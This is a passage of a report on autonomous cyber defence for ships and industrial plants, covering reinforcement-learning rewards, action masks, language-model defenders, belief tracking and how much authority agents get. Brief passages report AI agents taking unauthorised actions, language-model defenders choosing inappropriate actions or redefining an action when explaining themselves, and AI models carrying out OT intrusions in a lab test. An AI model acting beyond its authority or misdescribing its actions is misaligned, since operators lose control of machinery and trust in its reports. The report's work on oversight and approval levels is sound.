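The agents win or lose only at the end of an episode, which gives an untrained agent little to learn from. Wilson and colleagues therefore added two other kinds of reward. The state reward, also given at the end, subtracts points for devices that became infected and for healthy devices that the agents contained and did not recover. It subtracts more for controllers that run machinery than for consoles, and the weights draw on an analysis of how failures affect a generic IPMS. The action reward subtracts points during the episode each time an agent acts on a device, and more if the infection there is advanced.

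Agents trained on the state reward alone learned to win earlier in training than agents trained on the full reward mixture. But they still took about 10 steps to win, while the others got down to 3.18. Wilson and colleagues call the slower agents "lazy", although they took more actions than they needed. A 10-step win earns the same state reward as a 3-step win if the same devices were infected, so the state reward doesn't discourage extra steps. When every action carries a penalty, and acting on advanced infections carries a larger one, an agent earns the most reward by acting early and taking few actions.

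Silva and colleagues built the importance of each device into the reward more directly. At each step, their agent gains 1 point for correctly resetting a disrupted device and loses a weight, w(d), for every device d that is out of action. The loss applies whether the attacker or the agent's own reset caused the outage, so even a correct reset incurs a penalty. They calculated the weights from simulation experiments. A shipbuilder could similarly derive weights from the device-by-device analysis that engineers use to trace the effects of containment.

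More recent work casts doubt on elaborate rewards, at least in office networks. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) compared several rewards on two office-network simulators, training 25 agents for each combination tested. The conventional rewards combine many penalties for actions and for compromised machines. The simplest alternative gives 1 point for each step in which no machine is compromised, and 0 otherwise. A variant also subtracts 1 point when every machine is compromised.

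In the more abstract simulator, with networks of 2 to 50 machines, agents trained on the conventional reward had an average of 6.2 machines compromised at a time. The average was 2.7 with the simplest reward and 2.0 with the variant. A reward that only punished the loss of the whole network did worst, at 10.3, partly because a defender stops receiving the penalty as it improves. In the more detailed simulator, MiniCAGE, the simplest reward did better by a much smaller margin, 1.29 to 1.41. Agents trained on it also used the disruptive "restore" action less, even though the reward did not penalise its use.

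Two of the MiniCAGE results are less encouraging for a ship. Agents trained on the simplest reward let the attacker disrupt the most important server 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03 for agents trained on the conventional reward. In the worst 5 per cent of tests, they had 3.1 machines compromised, compared with 2.0. They kept the attacker mostly among the users' computers, which is a sensible way to protect an office. On a ship, the equivalent of that server is the propulsion or cooling system, and a defender that lets the attacker disrupt it more often is worse even if fewer machines are compromised elsewhere on the network.

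The success of the simple reward also seems to contradict BMT's finding that a more detailed reward produced faster wins. The results probably differ because of when the agent receives points. Bates and colleagues reward the agent at every step, so it loses a point for each step with a compromised machine and has a reason to act quickly without a separate penalty for slowness. They also warn that simple rewards work partly because their episodes begin with a clean network. IPMSRL episodes begin with an infection, so an untrained agent would seldom receive the reward. An agent rewarded only for the absence of infection could also isolate half the ship without penalty. A ship version would have to reward the agent for each step with no infected or contained devices, which is BMT's rule for a win applied at every step.

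Bates and colleagues recommend randomising whether the attacker or the defender moves first at each step, because real attackers don't take turns. On their 50-machine network, agents trained with the best reward had 0.9 machines compromised when the attacker always moved first, and 18 when the order was random, which sometimes let the attacker move twice in a row.

A reward can also include penalties that its users do not know about. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) audits CAGE Challenge 4, a widely used office-network benchmark. The simulator subtracts a point every time a defender orders a machine restored, but the published reward tables omit this penalty. It accounted for 41 per cent of the points lost by KEEP, one of the benchmark's two reference defenders, so KEEP's score reflects much more than the damage done by the attacker.

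### False alerts, action masks and staged training

BMT's second study, *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency* (Wilson, Holmes and colleagues, 2024), made the ship harder to defend by adding false and late alerts, and set three levels of difficulty. At the easy level, every alert is correct and immediate and every action works. At the medium level, each device has a 1 per cent chance of a false alert at every step, 10 per cent of real alerts fail to appear, alerts about the earliest stages of an attack arrive one step late, and 10 per cent of actions fail. At the hard level, the false alert rate rises to 3 per cent, a quarter of real alerts fail to appear, early-stage alerts arrive two steps late, and a quarter of actions fail. On a network of 20 devices, a 3 per cent rate would produce about 0.6 false alerts per step, and the study's single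 agent can take only one action per step.

For comparison, a cyber security expert helped write a defender with fixed rules. At each step it goes down this list and takes the first action that applies:

1. Contain a device that has an alert and is next to a critical node.
2. Recover a critical node that is offline.
3. Contain any other device that has an alert.
4. Eradicate the infection on a device that has an alert and is next to a critical node.
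5. Eradicate the infection on any other device that has an alert.
6. Recover a contained device.
7. Wait.

The rules beat plain PPO at all three levels. PPO came close at the easy level but fell far behind at the medium one, even after 2.5 million training steps. Wilson and colleagues then tried two ways to improve it.

The actor gives each action a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. An action mask leaves the scores of permitted actions unchanged and adds a very large negative number to the scores of forbidden ones. If the scores are 2 for "contain", 1.5 for "recover" and 1 for "wait", the probabilities are about 51, 31 and 19 per cent. When the device is not contained, there is nothing to recover, so the mask reduces the score for "recover" by, say, a billion. Its probability becomes effectively zero, and the other two rise to about 73 and 27 per cent. The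 agent therefore no longer needs thousands of episodes to learn that recovering a working console is pointless.

BMT's masks stop the agent from containing or cleaning a device that has no alert, containing a device twice, or cleaning or recovering a device before containing it. They also stop it from recovering a critical node that is already online, or giving a device a new command while an earlier one is still in progress. The last restriction addresses a problem that Rice and colleagues later measured in CAGE Challenge 4, where the simulator silently discards commands to a busy agent but still applies the penalty for discarded restores. When they switched off KEEP's check for this, its score fell by about 100 points, from about −190.

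Staged training, usually called curriculum learning, starts the agent on the easy level and moves it up when its score stops improving. Wilson and colleagues moved the unmasked agent to the medium level after 850,000 steps and to the hard level after 1.7 million, and its score dropped sharply each time. The masked agent learned faster, so they moved it up after 250,000 and 750,000 steps.

| Defender | Easy | Medium | Hard |
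|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 0.988 | 0.883 | −1.895 |
| Plain PPO | 0.977 | 0.104 | −2.791 |
| PPO with masks | 0.977 | 0.816 | −0.743 |
| PPO with staged training | – | – | −0.569 |
| PPO with both | – | – | 0.137 |

These are average rewards per episode, not win rates, and they can fall below −1 because penalties add up on top of a loss. They are not comparable with the first study's scores because the second paper uses one agent instead of two and describes a loss as all the critical nodes being compromised, whereas the first required only one.

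Staged training scored higher than plain PPO with only about 800,000 training steps at the hard level, compared with 2.5 million for plain PPO. Masking reached a similar score in under a million total steps. The agent that combined staged training and masking was the only defender whose score averaged above zero at the hard level, but its score was still far below what the same methods achieve when the alerts are reliable.

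The rules still beat the masked agent at the easy and medium levels. Learning did better only at the hard level, where, as Wilson and colleagues point out, the rules cannot tell a false alert from a real one and choose at random between alerts of equal priority. They suggest that the learned agents may have found better ways to prioritise, which are difficult to write as rules. The whole policy may be hard to write that way, but a rule such as "wait for a second alert before containing a device far from any critical node" takes one line. The hand-written defender was deliberately basic, and a fairer comparison would allow some time to improve it for the hard level. The masks are also expert rules, so the best result came from combining rules and learning.

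Masks also have drawbacks. The policy is trained with the masks in place, so whoever installs the agent has to install them too. The mask against containing a device with no alert prevents the agent from blocking equipment before any attack, as the convoy agents did. But it also prevents the agent from isolating an infected device that has not raised an alert, or a healthy neighbour that is about to be infected. None of BMT's masks specifically protects machinery, and Wilson and colleagues leave safety-based masks to future work.

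Each PPO score in the table comes from four training runs, which may be too few to show how much scores vary between runs. Rice and colleagues repaired faults in KEEP's training program and retrained it three times with its published method. The average scores ranged from −317 to −190, and one matched the published agent. A navy that trained and installed a single agent could easily get one of the worse ones.

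### Language models as defenders

A policy trained with PPO is specific to the network it trained on. BMT and its partner ADSP tested this on the ship simulator as part of the ARCD programme. According to Frazer-Nash, a technique that teaches the agent to predict its own future observations handled unfamiliar tasks better than PPO, but techniques of this kind often needed more data to retrain. Large language models could avoid the need for retraining, because a person can describe a new network to them in words.

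ADSP tested GPT-4 on the same simulator, giving it a description of the situation and having it choose actions without any training on the task. It won 90 per cent of its episodes on the simulated ship and all of them on PrimAITE, QinetiQ's office-network simulator. The newsletter does not give the difficulty level for the ship, so the ship result cannot be compared with those of BMT's trained agents. ADSP also found that the model maintained its performance in slightly altered environments only to the extent that its existing knowledge was relevant.

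Another ARCD supplier, Tulpa, gave a team of language models separate jobs, such as detection, prediction and criticism. The team scored −125.4 on a simulated network where a leading reinforcement learning method scored −273. But it often chose unpredictable or inappropriate actions, and Tulpa concluded that this limited its use in high-risk settings. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) reports related faults in CAGE Challenge 4. The language model sometimes misread which agent had sent a message, or changed the definition of an action when explaining its choice. It was also more active than KEEP, which mostly monitored and waited. This was partly because the researchers had left the "sleep" action out of its instructions to keep it busy, though on a ship doing nothing is often the right response to an alert.

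By 2026, language models were matching or beating trained agents on several office-network tests. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) lists a defender built purely on a language model that equalled the strongest reinforcement learning agent submitted to CAGE Challenge 2, without retraining. That benchmark is somewhat weaker than it sounds, because BAE Systems trained new attackers against the challenge's winner for ARCD and found it highly exploitable.

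The most detailed comparison is by Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*. They split the defender into a planner that chooses which part of the network to defend and an executor that chooses the action to take there. They tested six language models on networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 machines. For each network they trained a separate PPO defender, but they did not train the language models on any of them.

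| Defender | 15 machines | 100 machines | 1,010 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained for each network | 5.3% | 14.9% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B in both roles | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Trendyol-70B, specialised in security, in both roles | 1.3% | 8.7% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B in both roles | 10.6% | 17.9% | 17.0% |

The figures show the percentage of steps in which the attacker moved to another machine. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B did about equally well on all three networks. When it only planned and a PPO agent carried out the plan, the attacker succeeded in 11.8 per cent of steps on the largest network, so the model's main advantage was in choosing individual actions. Although Trendyol-70B is as large as the best model and was adapted for cyber security, it did only slightly better than PPO on the largest network. Llama-3.3-70B dates from 2024, and stronger models are now available, so these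 results probably understate what a language model can do on this task.

The results give much less information about how the defence would disrupt a ship's operations. Doppalapudi and colleagues let the defender place a decoy, isolate a machine or do nothing, but not reconnect a machine. They penalised the defender for isolating a healthy machine but did not report how often it did so. Since each episode lasted 100 steps, an attacker success rate of 1 per cent means about one successful move per episode. A defender could achieve that by isolating machines freely. The tests also used a scripted attacker and one random seed, with 20 episodes for each configuration. IPMSRL would be a stricter test in one respect, because the defender must return every device to service to win.

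Such a model would also be difficult to run at sea. Doppalapudi and colleagues used a data-centre graphics processor, and a ship with an intermittent connection would have to carry its own. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), which had a contributor from Canada's defence research agency, describes a way to make the defender smaller. A language model with 8 billion parameters first beat a baseline reinforcement learning agent on a modified CAGE Challenge 2. The researchers then trained a small agent to copy the language model's decisions. The small agent has 64,910 parameters, about 120,000 times fewer, and keeps much of the defensive ability. It should also be easier to test because it can only choose from a fixed list of actions, but like other trained policies, it may need retraining when the network changes.

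Language models can also help during training, without controlling the ship. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to propose rewards for simulated attackers and defenders with different styles, such as a stealthy attacker or a proactive defender. Designing these rewards by hand takes experts a lot of work. Engineers can inspect a proposed reward before training starts and reject one that penalises the defender too little for stopping a pump.

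A language model that controls equipment needs a barrier between its text and the network. *PocketAgents* (2026) calls it unsafe to let a model operate enforcement tools directly, or to have software turn its free-form prose into network changes. Doppalapudi and colleagues required each answer to follow a fixed format, and every answer in their tests was a valid choice. Valid choices can still be bad, so a ship would also need to check them against rules like BMT's masks. The same program could apply those rules to a language model and to a PPO agent, since it only needs to know the chosen action and the device's state.

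## Judging an attack from incomplete and false alerts

An agent that intervened at every alert would often disrupt healthy equipment. Wilson and colleagues used a 3 per cent false alert rate for the hard level of their ship simulator. At that rate, the chance of at least one false alert among 20 devices in a step is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 per cent, and a 50-step episode produces about 30 false alerts. Real alerts can also fail to appear, so the absence of alerts is only weak evidence that there is no attack.

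On a real ship, these alerts would add to the ordinary machinery alarms. Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships, collected alarm data from 11 vessels (The Maritime Executive, 2026). Fewer than half stayed within 30 alarms an hour, the target for industries on shore, and one cruise ship peaked at about 2,600 a day.

### Why most alerts are false when attacks are rare

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alerts if attacks are rare enough. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through the arithmetic for a small office network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector catches both intrusions and also flags one harmless event in 100,000, it raises about one false alert a day, and two thirds of its alerts are real. If it instead flags one harmless event in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alerts a day, and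 only 2 per cent of its alerts are real.

Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff tolerate, so he turned to research on operators in power stations, steel mills and large ships. That research suggested that most operators would lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false. Erbacher, at the US Army Research Laboratory, wrote in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) that false alarms were still a problem.

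Repeated alerts can make an infection probable even if it was unlikely at first. At the simulator's hard level, an infected device raises an alert in 75 per cent of steps and a healthy one in 3 per cent, so each alert multiplies the odds of infection by 25. Suppose that one console in 10,000 is infected (an invented figure). A console that has raised one alert then has about a 0.25 per cent chance of being infected. The chance rises to about 6 per cent after two alerts in a row, 61 per cent after three and 97.5 per cent after four. Each step without an alert divides the odds by about four.

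This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. A badly configured detection rule may raise the same false alert at every step, and then four alerts are hardly better evidence than one. The simulator generates each false alert independently, so an agent trained on it may learn to rely too much on repeated alerts. Every episode also begins with an infection, so the agent never trains on ordinary days, when almost every alert is false.

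### How much evidence is enough

For a defender with only one possible response, the best policy is to wait until the probability of an attack reaches some threshold α and then act. Hammar and Stadler (2021) proved this in *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* for an office network whose defender can only block the gateway to the outside. Blocking ends any intrusion but also ends the service. The defender gains 100 points for blocking during an intrusion and loses 100 for blocking before one. It also gains 10 points for each time step of service and loses 100 for each time step of unblocked intrusion.

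Blocking at the first alert was too early in 80 per cent of the simulated episodes. Intrusions began after five steps on average, so the figure would be higher on a network where attacks are rarer. The trained policies did much better without calculating the probability of an intrusion. They used running totals of alerts and login attempts, and usually blocked once alerts passed about 130. In *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, Hammar and Stadler (2025) extended the threshold result to a defender that can intervene several times.

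The right value of α depends on the consequences of an unnecessary intervention. For an OT defender, these include the effect on the machinery. The defender also usually has several components to choose between.

### A plant with two water tanks

*Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) studies this problem on a small emulated plant. Two PLCs each control a water tank. Three supervisory hosts (two operator consoles and an engineering workstation) can monitor and control both tanks. The attacker already has a foothold in the company's office network and tries to reach the tanks through one of these hosts.

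They describe the task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the actions taken now. "Partially observable" means that the defender never sees the state directly. The model has five main parts:

- The state records how far the attacker has got on each host, whether each tank's process is working or corrupted, and the attacker's last action. A host can be undiscovered, discovered, scanned, exploited or inspected, where "inspected" means that the attacker has learned how to control the PLCs from it. This gives 7,500 possible states.
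- The defender can do nothing, reset one host, reset one tank's process, or reset everything. A reset reboots the component, renews its credentials and changes its network address.
- Transition probabilities, written T(s′ | s, d), give the chance of moving from state s to state s′ when the defender takes action d.
- Observation probabilities, written Z(o | s′, d), give the chance of observing o in the new state. Each observation consists of six packet counts over 30 seconds: one for traffic between the subnets, one for each host's traffic with the office network, and one for each PLC's traffic with the supervisory network.
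- Costs apply to attacker progress, corrupted processes and resets. The defender tries to keep the total over an episode as low as possible.

None of the six counts measures the water level, so the agent has to infer from network traffic whether a tank is overflowing, which an engineer could see by looking at the tank. That traffic also includes routine readings and legitimate engineering work.

To estimate how traffic changes during an attack, Le and Stadler recorded traffic on the emulated plant for 40,000 periods, or about 14 days. Covering every combination of state and defensive action would have taken about 100 million periods, or roughly a century, so they estimated only how traffic depends on the attacker's current action. In this simplified model, an intruder who takes over a host and then does nothing produces the same traffic as no intruder, so the agent can suspect that host only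 because of what it observed earlier.

### Updating the belief

The agent's belief, b(s), is the probability it assigns to each state. After taking action d and observing o, it calculates a new belief:

b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, d) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, d) b(s) ÷ η

The sum predicts where the attacker could be by now, before the agent considers the new evidence. Multiplying by Z gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and dividing by η makes the probabilities add up to 1.

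As a simplified example with invented figures, take a host that is either clean or exploited. The agent puts the chance that it is exploited at 10 per cent, and a clean host has a 5 per cent chance of being exploited in each period. The prediction is therefore 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5 per cent. The agent then observes unusually heavy traffic, which occurs in 60 per cent of periods on an exploited host and 10 per cent on a clean one. The new belief is

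(0.145 × 0.6) ÷ (0.145 × 0.6 + 0.855 × 0.1) ≈ 50 per cent.

If traffic had been normal, the agent's belief would have fallen to about 7 per cent. A busy period is enough to raise serious suspicion here only because the agent was already somewhat suspicious.

The full calculation considers every pair of old and new states, about 56 million pairs for this plant. Le and Stadler call this infeasible. A modern computer could probably do it once every 30 seconds for a live plant this small, but one of their training runs has five million steps. The calculation is impossible for larger networks. Le and Stadler (2025) estimate in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* that an office-network benchmark with 11 hosts has around 10³⁹ states.

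### Approximating the belief with 500 guesses

Both studies by Le and Stadler replace the full calculation with a particle filter. It represents the belief by a set of complete guesses about the state, called particles. If 150 out of 500 particles have the first console exploited, the agent's belief that it is exploited is 30 per cent. The office-network version updates the set as follows:

1. Pick one of the current particles at random and set a simulator to that state.
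2. Apply the defender's last action in the simulator and let the simulated attacker act.
3. Keep the resulting state if the simulator produces the same observation as the real network, and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat until the new set is full.

In the example above, 50 of 500 particles would start with the host exploited, and about 72 would after the simulated attacker's move. Those particles fit the heavy traffic better, so they would make up about half of the new set. An exact match is much rarer with packet counts than with simple alerts, so filters for such data usually weight each particle by how well it fits the observation instead of discarding every particle that doesn't match exactly.

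The OT version uses 500 particles and summarises them for the policy. It calculates separate probabilities for each host, process and the attacker's last action, which reduces 7,500 probabilities to a few dozen. This loses the connections between components. If the evidence shows that exactly one of the two consoles is exploited but not which one, the summary gives 50 per cent for each. It would give the same figures if it were equally likely that both or neither were exploited.

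The filter also needs a description of how the attacker behaves, because it simulates the attacker's next move. Pogorelec (2026) identifies this requirement as a limitation of the results in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*. If an intruder takes a route that the simulated attacker never would, the filter may have no particle close to the truth. Rare attacks cause a similar problem. If intrusions began in only one period in 10,000, a set of 500 particles would usually contain no intrusion, even just after one had started. Le and Stadler's episodes avoid this because an attacker is always present.

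### When a reset is worth its cost

| Condition or action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Host undiscovered or discovered | 0 per period |
| Host scanned | 0.2 per period |
| Host exploited | 1.5 per period |
| Host inspected | 3.5 per period |
| Process corrupted | 10 per period |
| Reset one host | 2 |
| Reset one process | 3 |
| Reset everything | 12 |

Le and Stadler compare their learned policy with a simple threshold rule that uses the same costs. For each component, the rule multiplies the probability of each condition by its cost and adds up the results. If any process scores more than 3, the cost of resetting it, the rule resets the process with the highest score. Otherwise it does the same for hosts, with a threshold of 2.

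Suppose the agent believes that a host is inspected with probability 0.6, exploited with probability 0.3 and merely scanned with probability 0.1. Its score is

0.6 × 3.5 + 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 2.57,

which is more than 2, so the rule resets the host.

For a process, the score is 10 times the probability of corruption, so the rule resets a process once corruption is more than 30 per cent likely. If the belief is accurate, about seven in ten resets made right at that threshold would be of healthy processes. That is reasonable if a reset really costs less than a third as much as one period of corruption. If resetting a chilled water plant cost 8 on the same scale, the agent would have to be 80 per cent sure. The cost table should reflect the engineers' analysis of the machinery, but a single figure per reset cannot express all of it. For example, the tenth restart of a chilled water pump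 in quick succession does more harm than the first, because the water has had no time to cool.

The threshold rule also counts only the penalty expected in the next period. A host that is certainly exploited incurs 1.5 points per period, less than the 2 points for a reset, so the rule does not reset it, even though two more periods would incur 3 points. A process with a 20 per cent chance of corruption incurs an expected 2 points per period, so waiting two periods without new evidence incurs a larger penalty than resetting it. A policy that counts penalties over several periods may therefore reset even earlier than the rule, and interrupt healthy processes more often.

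### What the learned policy added

Le and Stadler trained their policy with PPO, the same method as the ship agents, against three simulated attackers. One headed for the tanks as fast as possible, one explored first, and one avoided components that the defender had recently reset. Training took about an hour on an Apple laptop processor. In simulation, the learned policy had lower total costs than the threshold rule against all three attackers. Both in simulation and on the emulated plant, it performed nearly as well as a policy trained with full knowledge of the system's state and the attacker's actions.

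The threshold rule also uses a belief, so its higher costs suggest that learning improved the choice of action. Better thresholds could probably achieve some of that improvement. For example, lowering the host threshold from 2 to 1 would make the rule reset a host that is certainly exploited, and an engineer could still check the rule by hand. Le and Stadler did not compare against a tuned version.

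Policies trained directly on packet counts, without a belief, had higher costs, and a policy given the last four observations tended to do worse than one given only the latest. The belief seems to have been a more useful summary of the past than the raw counts. Pogorelec notes that it could be useful even without a learned policy, since a console could display the probability that each host is exploited.

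Le and Stadler state that their work does not yet consider operational safety, and they plan to add safety constraints when they test the method on an industrial testbed. Nothing yet prevents the agent from resetting both processes at once if doing so lowers the expected total cost. The model also assumes that every reset takes effect immediately. The high cost of corruption encourages the agent to protect the tanks from the attacker, but the agent could still reset a process when the plant cannot tolerate it.

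### An earlier comparison with a fixed playbook

*Autonomous Attack Mitigation for Industrial Control Systems* (Mern, Hatch and colleagues, 2021) had already given an industrial defender a belief. It simulated a much larger plant, with 30 workstations, three servers and 50 PLCs. Each step represented an hour, and an attack could develop over several months. In any hour there was a 5 per cent chance of a false alert at the lowest severity, 0.5 per cent at the middle level and 0.25 per cent at the highest. A full run of 5,000 hours would therefore produce, on average, about 250, 25 and 12 false alerts respectively.

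Their filter kept a separate belief about each computer. To keep the calculation manageable, it used summary figures, such as the total number of compromised computers, instead of the exact state of every other computer. Mern and colleagues compared the learned defender with a fixed playbook, a partly random defender, and a set of expert rules that used the same belief as the learned defender. Under the playbook, a single alert started a series of scans and repairs on the affected computer. The series depended on the alert's severity and ended when the scans found nothing more.

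| Defender | PLCs offline at the end | Disruption per hour | Computers compromised on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 0 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| Fixed playbook | 0 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Expert rules using the belief | 5.6 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Partly random | 0 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

The learned defender protected the PLCs no better than the playbook did, but caused nearly 30 per cent less disruption. Even the partly random defender kept every PLC running, so the standard attack was not a very demanding test. The expert rules protected the PLCs least well even though they had the belief, so a defender can estimate the attacker's position reasonably well and still respond badly.

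The defenders differed more clearly when Mern and colleagues changed the attacker. Against a faster, less cautious attacker, the playbook ended with an average of 0.45 PLCs offline, while the learned defender still lost none. Against attackers that were better at hiding their traces, both defenders eventually failed, but the playbook failed sooner and more sharply. The learned defender had not trained on either variation. Most playbooks in use at the time left the important decisions to human analysts, but this one was more automated, so the results do not show that the learned defender would have beaten a staffed security team.

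### Responses between waiting and resetting

An agent can respond to weak evidence without interrupting the plant. In *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks*, Ghanem (2026) proposes an agent that responds to moderate suspicion by recording more traffic, asking for stronger authentication or setting up decoy files. An unusual login might justify only extra logging. If the same session then starts engineering software on a computer that has never run it, the combined evidence may justify restricting commands to the PLCs. A separate safety check can reject any action the agent proposes and substitute a harmless default, such as making no change.

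Ghanem tested this in 1,000 simulated attacks on a small factory. Attackers reached the physical process in 3.3 per cent of them, compared with 7.1 per cent when fixed rules responded to individual signals and 24.7 per cent with the factory's existing defences alone. False alarms fell to 11 a day, from 22 with the fixed rules. But a factory attacked once a month would still have about 330 false alarms for each real attack. The simulation also assumed reliable data from the remote-access gateway and the engineering workstation, which an intruder might be able to falsify.

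The defender can also investigate. In the simulation by Mern and colleagues, it could assign a human analyst to a computer. The analyst took eight hours and found malware half the time, or a quarter of the time if the attacker had cleaned up. Ships seldom have such an analyst, but their engineers can check the machinery. Le and Stadler's agent has no action for asking them to do so.

A rough calculation with their costs shows when asking an engineer would help. Suppose a process has a 30 per cent chance of being corrupted, and an engineer can find out for certain at a cost of 0.5. If the answer comes within the same 30-second period, the expected cost is 0.5 for the check plus 0.3 × 3 for a reset if the process is corrupted, or 1.4. Resetting straight away costs 3. If the answer takes one period longer, the possible corruption adds 0.3 × 10 = 3, which brings the expected cost of asking to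 4.4 and makes it worse than resetting. A real tank may take many minutes to reach a dangerous level, in which case a cost of 10 for every 30 seconds greatly overstates the harm from waiting.

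## Deciding which actions need an operator's approval

An agent can ask an engineer to look at a tank, or ask for permission to reset it, but both requests take time. If it never asks, it will sometimes interrupt healthy machinery. But waiting for approval at every step removes the agent's speed advantage, as Lohn and colleagues point out, and may make it too slow to stop a real attack. They also note that even human defenders rarely have full authority to act without approval. Designers therefore have to decide how much authority the agent has over each action.

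### Four levels of authority

| Level | What the agent does | If the operator does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Recommends an action that the operator has to carry out | Nothing happens |
| Approval mode | Recommends an action and carries it out if the operator accepts | Nothing happens |
| Countdown | Announces an action and carries it out after a set time unless the operator vetoes it | The action goes ahead |
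| Automatic mode | Acts, then reports to the operator | The action stands |

An agent that only advises needs no connection for sending commands, so an attacker who takes it over cannot use it to stop a pump. But the operator then has to isolate a controller without the agent's help, and an engineer with no cyber security training may not know how. Approval mode avoids this problem because the agent does the technical work once the operator approves it.

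The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale of automation in 1978, in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. It runs from level 1, where a person does everything, to level 10, where the computer does everything and need not involve the person. Advice only is level 4, approval mode is level 5, a countdown is level 6 and automatic mode is level 7. From level 8 upwards the computer no longer has to tell the operator what it did, which could make it harder for engineers to find out why a pump stopped.

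Dstl's Intelligent Ship project used a coarser scale for naval command systems. *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2*, by Tate and Cooke, describes three categories: decision support, augmenting and fully automated. The best choice depends on the time available, the risk and the complexity of the decision. The project applied the scale to a simulated air-defence scenario to find when speed or complexity would put the most pressure on the crew.

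On the Intelligent Ship, the level could also change during operation. For example, an operator might take manual control in peacetime to stay in practice and learn the automation's limits. Tate and Cooke compare this with driver assistance in cars, where drivers always need to know what they are responsible for. They call for a clear policy on when levels change but don't specify what it should be.

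Lohn and colleagues suggest a scale of autonomy like the one for self-driving cars, with the level depending on how complex an action is and how much harm a mistake would do. The car scale rates a whole driving system, but a single defensive agent could have different levels for different actions. For example, it could lock an account automatically but need approval to restart a PLC. Setting levels by action makes better use of the agent, but the operator has to keep track of which actions it can take alone. According to Frazer-Nash, the ARCD supplier Tulpa was building a console for managing agents at different levels of autonomy, and had interviewed more than ten military stakeholders about what they needed.

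### Rules of engagement

In the armed forces, rules of engagement set out when troops may use force and who must authorise it. For a defensive agent, they set out which actions it may take, on which equipment, in what circumstances and with whose approval. BMT's action masks mostly removed actions that were impossible or pointless. A rule of engagement can also restrict a useful action, for example by letting the agent restart a propulsion controller without approval in harbour but not at sea.

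Frazer-Nash expected the "cyber first aid" agent to be the first ARCD concept to apply such rules, through changes to how it selects actions. The agent, made by Exalens, can trigger a containment action or recommend it to the operator. Containment is meant to gain time for a proper repair. Frazer-Nash traces the idea for the rules to "Authorised bounds for autonomous agents", a briefing paper from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that recommended them. Frazer-Nash describes the briefing in one sentence and gives no example of a rule, so it is unclear which actions the NCSC would reserve for people.

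The NCSC's public advice of August 2026 is more specific, although it covers AI agents in general rather than control systems. The centre issued it after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions, and plans to replace it with formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The technology news site DIGIT reports that the NCSC advises that an agent's instructions should state which actions it may take and when it should stop and ask for approval. How closely people need to be involved depends on what could happen if the agent does something unexpected.

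The NCSC also warns against relying on written instructions alone. A language model working on a long task may lose an important instruction when its software compresses earlier conversation. A separate program should therefore enforce rules such as "never restart the steering controller under way without approval" by checking every command before it reaches the network.

It is less clear who should write the rules. In 2023, Lohn and colleagues found that companies, not policymakers, were deciding how much autonomy cyber defence products had, and that commercial secrecy made their reasons hard to examine. Under the UK's Cyber Shield plan, The Record reports, the organisations that own critical national infrastructure would control the agents defending it. A port or water company could then set its own limits, which makes sense because its engineers know what each machine can tolerate.

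### How much time there is to ask

Recent tests suggest that an operator may have only minutes to respond. In October 2026 the US consultancy Booz Allen published a test of AI models in an isolated OT laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. They navigated unfamiliar industrial systems, adapted when blocked, and moved physical equipment. From a foothold at the edge of the network, they reached an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

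If the first alert comes two minutes into such an attack, an operator who takes five minutes to answer can still approve containment before the attacker reaches the control network. If it comes after 14 minutes, the operator has about two minutes to notice, understand and answer the request. The test therefore supports automatic action most strongly when detection is late.

Booz Allen's *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* reports that, on an office network, a conventional security team took 45 minutes to get from the first alert to the incident commander's approval, while an automated attacker needed six minutes to take full control of the network's accounts and computers. The research was for a Booz Allen product that simulates such attackers, so the company had an interest in the result. Much of the 45 minutes probably went on investigating the alert and passing it up the chain of command.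 A ship's engineer who is already at the console and has authority to approve an isolation could respond much faster.

The time available is also likely to shrink. For *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Each time the institute multiplied the computing power a model could use, the model's performance rose by a similar amount, with no sign of levelling off. The tests measured how far the models got, not how fast, but the results mean that attackers can get further by spending more on computing power.

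However, an attack often contains slow steps. Lohn and colleagues note that large files take time to copy and that even automated attackers may move slowly to avoid detection. The machinery can also respond slowly. In the earlier chilled water plant example, the crew had 16 minutes between the pump stopping and the electronics overheating.

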